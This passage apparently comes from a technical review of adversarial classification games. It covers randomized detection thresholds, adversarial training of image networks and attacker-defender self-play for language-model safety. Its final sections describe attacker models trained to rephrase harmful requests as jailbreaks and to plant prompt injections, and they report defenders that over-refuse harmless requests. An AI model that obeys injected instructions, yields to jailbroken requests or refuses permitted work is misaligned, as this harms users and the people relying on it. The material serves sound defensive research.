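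Two other parts of the set-up may explain its robustness. The learner could not give any word a mean weight above a limit $W$, which Rota Bulò and colleagues tuned between 0.01 and 1. A low limit forces the filter to spread its evidence over many words, and Rota Bulò and colleagues credit evenly spread weights for the good results on spam. They also kept the means of the altered features between 0 and 1, so the imagined sender could not plan on negative amounts of a word. Testing a Nash SVM with the same two limits would show whether the distributions add any robustness.

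### Mixing over thresholds

The value of randomizing is clearer when the outcome is all or nothing. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, an attacker chooses an attack $v$ from a finite set. The attacker receives a reward $R(v)$ whether or not the defender detects the attack, but loses $c_d$ if the defender detects it. The defender, who is the learner, loses what the attacker gains, plus $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm.

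An invented app store has four honest developers for every malicious one. A malicious app can show fake ads at level 1, 2 or 3, which earns its developer 1, 2 or 3. Detection costs the developer 4 in future business, and the store gains what the developer loses. Among honest apps, 60% look like level 1, 30% like level 2 and 10% like level 3, and each false alarm costs the store 2. The table shows what happens if malicious developers know the store's rule, with costs given per malicious developer.

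| Store's rule | Developer's best level | Developer's gain | False alarm rate | Store's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag nothing** | 3 | 3 | 0% | 3.0 |
| **Flag level 3** | 2 | 2 | 10% | 2.8 |
| **Flag levels 2 and 3** | 1 | 1 | 40% | 4.2 |
| **Flag everything** | 3 | −1 | 100% | 7.0 |
| **Random rule** | any | 1 | 12.5% | 2.0 |

No fixed rule is part of an equilibrium. If the store flags level 3, developers switch to level 2, and if it then flags level 2 instead, they return to level 3. The random rule draws a threshold for each app. With probability 1/4 it flags levels 2 and 3, with probability 1/4 only level 3, and otherwise nothing. It therefore detects level 2 with probability 1/4 and level 3 with probability 1/2, so every level earns the developer 1 on average. The store's cost falls to 2, even though developers know the probabilities.

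At equilibrium, malicious developers choose levels 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. They choose level 2 three times as often as level 3, the same ratio as among honest apps. This makes the store indifferent between flagging and ignoring apps at either of those two levels.

#### How the game becomes tractable

With $|V|$ possible attacks, there are $2^{|V|}$ ways to decide which ones to flag. Dritsoula and colleagues reduce this number in three steps.

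1. The players' expected payoffs depend only on the probability that the defender flags each attack, not on which combination of classifiers produces it.
2. At equilibrium, this probability never falls as the reward rises, provided that honest users sometimes produce every pattern. Otherwise an attacker would prefer the attack with the higher reward and the lower risk.
3. A random choice among thresholds on the reward can produce any such pattern of probabilities. There are only $|V| + 1$ thresholds, including one so high that it flags nothing.

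Since the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, linear programming can solve it. Dritsoula and colleagues also give a faster algorithm and explicit formulas. Except at the ends of the range of thresholds in use, each threshold's probability is the gap to the next lower reward divided by $c_d$, which is 1/4 in the app store. For attacks with a detection probability strictly between 0 and 1, the attacker's probabilities are proportional to those of honest users.

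In Dritsoula and colleagues' numerical example, a user accesses a valuable server up to 100 times, and each access earns an attacker 1. Honest users average 20 accesses, and one user in five is an attacker. Detection costs the attacker 120, and a false alarm costs the defender 140. Their formulas imply that attackers make at least 23 accesses. The defender gives each threshold from 24 to 100 a probability of 1/120 and flags nobody about 36% of the time, so even a user with 100 accesses, which practically no honest user makes, can escape. They call this kind of result somewhat counter-intuitive. The 64% chance of being flagged is enough to deter a rational attacker, who would gain no more from 100 accesses than from 23. But always flagging users with 100 accesses would cause almost no false alarms and would protect the defender against careless attackers.

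Mixed thresholds also help under other payoffs. Lisý et al. (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, found that randomizing over a network intrusion detector's thresholds forces attackers into less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected cost.

### When the defender does not know the attacker's type

Roussillon and Loiseau's game has a prior over several types of attacker and also covers ordinary spam, which Dritsoula and colleagues' payoffs do not fit. An attacker of type $i$ gains $U_i^u(v)$ if attack $v$ goes undetected and loses $U_i^d(v)$ if the defender detects it.

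Their solution starts from the most that the defender is willing to let each type gain on average, $G_i$. The lowest detection probability that keeps every type within its limit is

$$\pi_G(v) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i \frac{U_i^u(v) - G_i}{U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)}\right\}.$$

The defender draws a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags $v$ if $\pi_G(v) \ge t$. The defender has to find only one number per type, however many features the data have. It can find these numbers by maximizing a concave function on a labelled sample, and this maximization is a linear program. As the sample grows, the probability that this gives an exactly optimal strategy approaches 1 exponentially fast.

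The credit card example uses 284,807 real transactions, of which 0.172% are fraudulent. Roussillon and Loiseau replace the real frauds with fraudsters who choose the amount $A$ strategically. There is one type, which gains $A$ if the bank lets the transaction through and nothing otherwise, so

$$\pi_G(A) = \max(0,\, 1 - G/A).$$

Every amount above $G$ then earns the fraudster exactly $G$ on average. Blocking a valid transaction costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of its amount. If $p_a$ is the share of frauds, the bank minimizes

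$$p_a\, G + (1 - p_a)\, \ell\; \mathbb{E}[\max(0, A - G)],$$

where the average is over valid transactions. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $G$ is the amount exceeded by a share $p_a / (\ell(1 - p_a))$ of valid transactions. For $\ell = 0.006$ this share is about 29%, and for $\ell = 0.074$ about 2.3%.

In Roussillon and Loiseau's results, the bank flags a €700 transaction with a probability of about 0.9 when $\ell = 0.006$ and about 0.1 when $\ell = 0.074$, so $G$ is roughly €70 and €630, respectively. They present the example as an illustration, not a system ready for use. The classifier uses only the transaction amount, and few customers would tolerate a bank that stops nine in ten of their €700 purchases.

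### What if attackers try again?

An attacker can send the same message many times, either to average out the randomness or simply to wait for a lucky draw.

An adversary can learn the probabilities by averaging over many predictions, but the random rules above already allow for that. The app store's cost of 2 assumes that developers know how often it flags each level, and the worst-case guarantee of Roussillon and Loiseau's equilibrium strategy also holds when the adversary knows the probabilities. Only the next draw has to stay secret. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) likewise let the learner publish its distribution and draw a new classifier for each prediction. The best random classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, since the learner can always put all the probability on a single classifier. They argue that it is strictly better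 if two fixed classifiers tie for best, both make mistakes, and people cannot game both with the same change. Their proof assumes that gaming always increases a classifier's errors as much as possible. This is reasonable for spammers, but honest people who adapt can reduce a classifier's errors.

Noisy weights offer less protection against averaging. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, discusses an SVM with Gaussian noise in its weights, which lowered the success rate of evasion only from 80% to 65% on some data sets. The noise has to be small enough to keep the classifier accurate, so its answers to an attacker's queries are mostly accurate too, and the attacker can use them to train a good copy.

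A more serious problem is that an attacker can keep trying until a random draw lets an input through. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a classifier catches an input with probability $p$ each time, it catches all $N$ attempts with probability only $p^N$. A phishing email that the filter blocks 90% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through at least once in 22 attempts. They also tested three randomized defences for image classifiers with the random draws fixed in advance. Two remained about as robust as before. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between two fixed draws brought it back to 83%.

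How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A mass spammer earns money in proportion to the mail delivered, and sending more copies does not raise the share that gets through. A phisher with one target needs only one success. Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts are cheap and carry no risk, whereas in Dritsoula and colleagues' game the detection cost represents future business lost through, for example, a ban from the app store. The credit card example has no such cost. A fraudster who could retry freely would need about ten attempts to get a €700 payment past a bank that flags 90% of them, and would end up with the full €700 rather than the €70 that a single attempt yields on average.

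One remedy is to make the random draw only once for each input, so that repeating a query always returns the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026) does this to defend classifiers against people who copy them through queries. But the classifier then repeats its mistakes on the same inputs. In spam filtering, a sender could also get a new draw by changing a single character, unless the draw depends only on features that are hard to change.

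*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing several classifiers in advance and always using their majority vote. It proves that this fixed classifier has an adversarial loss close to that of the randomized classifier. But a fixed classifier is predictable. In the app store, only a quarter of the draws flag level 2, so with enough draws the majority vote would almost certainly pass it every time. Malicious developers could then choose level 2 and gain 2 instead of 1.

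## Does the approach carry over to deep networks and language models?

Deep networks fall outside the theorems on equilibria. Those theorems need each player's cost to be convex in that player's own choice. A deep network violates this even when its loss is convex, because its score contains products of weights from different layers. In the smallest possible network, the first layer multiplies a message's only feature by $u$ and the second multiplies the result by $v$. For a spam message with $x = 1$, the logistic loss and $\rho_L = 0.1$, the learner's cost is

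$$\log(1 + e^{-uv}) + 0.05\,(u^2 + v^2).$$

The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both have a cost of 0.418, but their midpoint, (0, 0), has a cost of 0.693. A convex cost would be at most 0.418 there, so this cost is not convex.

The existence proof fails because it requires a single best response that varies continuously, or at least a convex set of best responses. Here the learner has two best responses, at about (1.48, 1.48) and (−1.48, −1.48), and every point between them is worse. The uniqueness proof also fails, because a pseudo-Jacobian cannot be positive definite where a player's own cost curves downwards. This tie is harmless because both pairs of weights define the same filter, but larger networks can also have equally good weights that classify new mail differently.

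The data generator has the same difficulty because a deep network's score is not linear in the message. With kernels, the data generator could avoid this by choosing vectors in a fixed feature space. A deep network learns its features, so the feature space changes whenever the learner changes the weights.

Some of the theory carries over to deep networks when the game is zero-sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) replaces each player's networks with a finite list of representative ones and lets the players choose from the lists at random, which yields an approximate equilibrium. It also warns that training may still circle an equilibrium without reaching it.

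### Adversarial training

Most work on robust deep networks concerns images, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a network misclassify a picture. The standard defence, adversarial training, is a worst-case method like those of Globerson and Roweis. For each training image $x$ with true class $y$, an imagined adversary picks an altered image $\dot{x}$ within a distance $\varepsilon$, and the learner trains on it. Ideally, the learner would solve

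$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\dot{x} - x| \le \varepsilon} e_w(\dot{x}, y)\right],$$

where $e_w$ is 1 if the network with weights $w$ misclassifies $\dot{x}$ and 0 if it does not. This is a zero-sum game. Since $e_w$ has no useful gradient, both players in practice use a smooth surrogate loss, usually the cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. The network computes a score $f_j$ for each class $j$, and the cross-entropy is

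$$\ell_w = -\log_2 p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

If the network is wrong, it assigns the true class a probability $p_y$ of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least 1. The cross-entropy is therefore never below $e_w$.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to giving both players this surrogate. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error rate, so a learner that lowers it to 0.1 guarantees an error rate of at most 0.1. Raising it gives the adversary no such guarantee, because the bound can be high while the network still classifies correctly.

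### An attack that misses an error

Their worked example has two features and three classes, with scores $f_1 = -x_2$, $f_2 = -x_1$ and $f_3 = x_1$. The input is $(0, -1)$, the true class is 1, and the adversary may move the input by up to 0.8.

| | Input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | Class 1 (right) |
| **Highest cross-entropy** | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.40 | Class 1 (right) |
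| **Highest margin** | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 1.33 | Class 3 (wrong) |

The adversary that maximizes the cross-entropy lowers the score of the true class, class 1, as far as it can. This raises the shares of both wrong classes, but neither overtakes class 1. The adversary could cause a misclassification by moving diagonally towards class 3 instead, because only one wrong class has to overtake class 1.

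The gap can be wider with more classes. A network with ten classes that gives the true class 11% and every other class at most 10% is right, with a cross-entropy of 3.18. If it gives the true class 49% and one wrong class 51%, it is wrong, with a cross-entropy of 1.03.

The problem does not arise with two classes, as in spam filtering. The logistic loss rises exactly when the score moves towards the wrong class, so if any permitted change to a message can cause an error, the change that maximizes the loss will cause one.

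### Two objectives

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to let the adversary maximize the margin by which the best wrong class beats the true one. The learner still minimizes the cross-entropy:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_w(\dot{x}^*, y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{x}^* \in \arg\max_{|\dot{x} - x| \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{j \ne y}\, \left(f_j(\dot{x}) - f_y(\dot{x})\right).$$

This is a bilevel problem, with the adversary responding to the learner's weights. The margin is smooth enough for gradient methods, and its maximum determines whether any attack can succeed. If the maximum is positive, the network misclassifies $\dot{x}^*$. If it is negative, the true class keeps the highest score under every permitted change.

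The BETA (best targeted attack) algorithm searches separately for the best change to an image towards each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. In adversarial training with BETA, the learner updates its weights on the changed image.

The case against the surrogate is stronger for testing a network than for training one. The cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error at every permitted image, so its maximum over those images is an upper bound on the worst-case error. If standard adversarial training lowered that maximum to 0.1 on average, at most 10% of images would have a harmful alteration. Training on surrogate attacks can therefore guarantee some robustness, although Robey and colleagues hold that it guarantees no improvement. The bilevel version minimizes a tighter bound, 1.33 instead of 1.40 in the worked example. Both guarantees assume the adversary finds the true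 maximum, which gradient search in a deep network may not do.

### Results on images

Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and let the adversary change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The comparison includes the standard method, PGD, which raises the cross-entropy in repeated gradient steps. It also includes two refinements of PGD, TRADES and MART. The table shows accuracy in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training, and the second is for the final version.

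| Training method | Unaltered images (best version) | PGD attack, 40 steps | BETA attack, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD, 10 steps** | 83.7 | 45.9, then 39.5 | 43.6, then 40.2 |
| **TRADES, 10 steps** | 81.6 | 47.8, then 42.9 | 44.3, then 41.0 |
| **MART, 10 steps** | 78.8 | 48.4, then 41.6 | 44.8, then 41.2 |
| **BETA, 10 steps** | 85.4 | 45.2, then 45.0 | 44.5, then 44.4 |
| **BETA, 20 steps** | 82.1 | 49.2, then 48.7 | 46.9, then 45.9 |

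The drop from the first number to the second is robust overfitting. Under PGD training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the learner first reduces its step size, then falls as training continues. With BETA, this accuracy hardly falls, which Robey and colleagues attribute to the adversary's better objective.

Stopping training when the network is at its best gives most of the benefit without BETA. With 10 steps, the best BETA network is about as robust as the others and more accurate on unaltered images. The 20-step version is more robust, but BETA is slow because it runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes. The evidence also comes from only one type of network and one dataset.

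The attack results only partly fit the theory. On the best PGD-trained network, BETA found more errors than PGD, reducing accuracy to 43.6% compared with 45.9% under PGD. On the final PGD-trained network, PGD found slightly more errors, even though it maximizes what is supposedly the wrong objective. The theory's guarantee is for the exact maximum, so it doesn't establish which search works better in practice.

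When used to test networks that others had trained, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a much more elaborate combination of attacks, and was about five times as fast. But an existing attack that also targets individual wrong classes did equally well or slightly better on all nine networks, so specialists in testing already knew much of the remedy. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the same argument and leaves open whether BETA converges and how much data training with it requires.

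In Robey and colleagues' game, the adversary wants the learner to make more errors, so the players' interests are strictly opposed. Their objectives differ only because neither player can optimize the number of errors directly, and each needs its own smooth substitute, or surrogate. In the games of Brückner and colleagues, the interests of the provider and the spammer are not strictly opposed, and this would be true even if both could optimize the number of errors directly. Correcting the surrogate therefore doesn't help a learner whose model wrongly assumes that the adversary gains from every mistake.

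### Attacker and defender models

Work on language models again involves players with different interests. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and some users rephrase such requests to get around the training. To prepare for such users, researchers train two models against each other. An attacker model, acting as the data generator, rewrites requests, and a defender model, acting as the learner, answers them.

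Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, started from a zero-sum game in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. A reward model scores each answer between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. They proved that at a Nash equilibrium every answer is safe, meaning its score is not negative. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the average below 0. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

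A defender that refuses every request is safe but useless, and *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that this is an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game that scores only malicious requests. Liu and colleagues avoid this by including harmless requests and letting the attacker win if the defender refuses one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the defender an additional reward for helpful answers to a separate set of harmless requests. The attacker cannot alter those requests, so this reward depends only on the defender. If these are the only rewards, the game still has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one, for the same reason that a regularizer on $w$ does not change the data generator's best response.

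In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the attacker and defender need separate objectives. Under zero-sum rewards, the attacker succeeds if it makes the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither helpful nor a good refusal. They think this is too easy for the attacker and expect such training to end far from the equilibrium, with a defender that is not robust. In their game, the attacker therefore gains only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The table shows who gains from each kind of answer.

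| | Helpful answer | Safe alternative | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Attacker | Defender | Neither |
| **Harmless request** | Defender | Attacker | Neither |

Gibberish is like a spam message without a sales pitch. The players' interests are opposed on harmless requests, as they were on legitimate mail in Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 model but not in the 2012 model.

### One equilibrium, on paper

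The game starts with a request $s$ of class $c$, harmful or harmless. The attacker $\pi_G$ rewrites it as a prompt $x$ with the same intent, and the defender $\pi_L$ sees only $x$ and gives an answer $y$. With Paulus and colleagues' rewards $R_L$ and $R_G$ turned into costs, each player minimizes

$$\theta_L = \mathbb{E}\left[-R_L(c, s, x, y) + \rho \log \frac{\pi_L(y \mid x)}{\pi_L^0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

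$$\theta_G = \mathbb{E}\left[-R_G(c, s, x, y) + \rho \log \frac{\pi_G(x \mid c, s)}{\pi_G^0(x \mid c, s)}\right].$$

The second term in each cost is a regularizer that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting version, $\pi_L^0$ or $\pi_G^0$. Among other things, it keeps the attacker's prompts readable.

Paulus and colleagues show that the equilibrium is unique if the policies are tabular. A tabular policy is a giant table with a separate list of probabilities for every possible input, and the player can set each list freely. For any one prompt, the defender's cost is then linear in its probabilities, apart from the regularizer, which is strongly convex. The unique best response is

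$$\pi_L^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_L^0(y)\, e^{R_L / \rho}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\rho = 0.5$. The better answer's probability then rises to $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or about 88%.

This best response does not depend on the attacker, which only influences how often each prompt appears. The attacker therefore faces a fixed opponent, and its own best response is unique by the same argument. Any positive $\rho$ is enough to guarantee this uniqueness, whereas Nash logistic regression needs a minimum amount of regularization because each player's choice depends on the other's.

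The argument has a gap even for tabular policies. The reward, and therefore the best response in the proof, depends on the original request and its class, but the real defender sees only the prompt. Paulus and colleagues note that a trained defender has to infer the request and its class. Suppose a prompt is ambiguous, and the reward is 1 for the right kind of answer and 0 for the wrong kind. With $\rho = 0.5$ and a starting model that is equally likely to decline or comply, the defender should decline with probability 83% if nine in ten such prompts come from harmful requests, and 17% if only one in ten does. The attacker influences that proportion by choosing how to rewrite each kind of request, so the defender's best response depends on the attacker and the proof no longer applies.

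A trained network differs more from the table because it uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Its loss is also not convex in those weights. The theory describes the goal of training but doesn't guarantee that the trained pair is an equilibrium.

### Safety and usefulness

Paulus and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with separate attacker and defender networks. They reject sharing weights between the roles because a model that can write attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. In each round, the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender gives two answers to each. A judge model compares pairs of answers, and both networks learn from its preferences.

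In the table, "zero-sum" is the method of Liu and colleagues and "separate" is the new one. The first column of numbers shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded using prompts prepared in advance, and the second shows the percentage that succeeded using an automated attack that adapts to the model. The third is a score for general helpfulness, and the last is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

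| Model and training | Prepared attacks | Adaptive attack | Helpfulness | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, original** | 31.6 | 45.0 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| **Qwen, zero-sum** | 16.8 | 37.2 | 52.2 | 98.4 |
| **Qwen, separate** | 4.7 | 7.2 | 61.3 | 94.4 |
| **Llama, original** | 25.0 | 42.5 | 33.6 | 98.8 |
| **Llama, zero-sum** | 14.9 | 23.7 | 13.6 | 72.8 |
| **Llama, separate** | 7.4 | 9.1 | 41.0 | 69.9 |

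The separate method made both models much safer without reducing their general helpfulness. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight. That fits Qwen, but Llama stopped answering almost a third of the harmless requests in this test. On a second test of harmless requests, Llama's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the size of the problem depends on the requests. Against an attack that uses unreadable text, which the method does not cover, the separate and zero-sum versions did about equally well.

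It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the separate rewards. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of in pairs, the success rate of the prepared attacks on Qwen rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. It rose to 19.9% when the networks generated their training text with their latest weights instead of a running average of their weights. A variant with separate rewards but a training algorithm closer to that of Liu and colleagues reached 14.9%, not far below the zero-sum method's 16.8%. Paulus and colleagues did not test their full method with zero-sum rewards, which would have isolated the effect.

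Freezing the attacker had little effect on the success rate of the prepared attacks, which was 5.1% after the change. It almost doubled the success rate of another set of attacks, from 8.5% to 16.6%. An adversary that adapts during training therefore seems to help, whatever the exact rewards.

### Larger games in 2026

*MAGIC* (2026) also gives the two models separate rewards but treats the contest as a sequential game, in which the attacker anticipates the defender's reply. The appropriate solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. With separate rewards, an ordinary Nash equilibrium may not ensure this, because the defender could answer such a prompt with gibberish and the attacker would have no reason to exploit it.

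*DACE* (2026) builds on this game and describes two ways training misses the equilibrium. The attacker converges on a few kinds of attack that work well, and the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones. *DACE* counters the first problem by rewarding varied attacks and the second by mixing old attacks back into the defender's training.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model at OpenAI with about as much computation as the company uses for the later training stages of its main models. The attacks are mostly prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. Against a single defender, this attacker also often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many different defenders created an incentive to look for each one's weaknesses.

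The rewards in this game are typically not opposites. The attacker gains if its injection works, and the defender gains if it resists the injection and completes its original task. If the defender ignores the injection but abandons the task, both lose. For injections a user types directly into the chat, the rewards are often symmetric.

In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. Later versions of the attacker were also better than earlier ones at breaking nearly all versions of the defender. This is a good sign, because players that cycled, as in the experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, would lose their skill against old opponents.

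OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate training data for GPT-5.6. The attacker no longer adapted, so GPT-5.6 learned a response to a fixed opponent rather than an equilibrium strategy. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the model fails on 0.05% of this attacker's direct injections and has kept its normal capabilities. On deliberately difficult injections in other material, from attacks and settings that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, the model's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.
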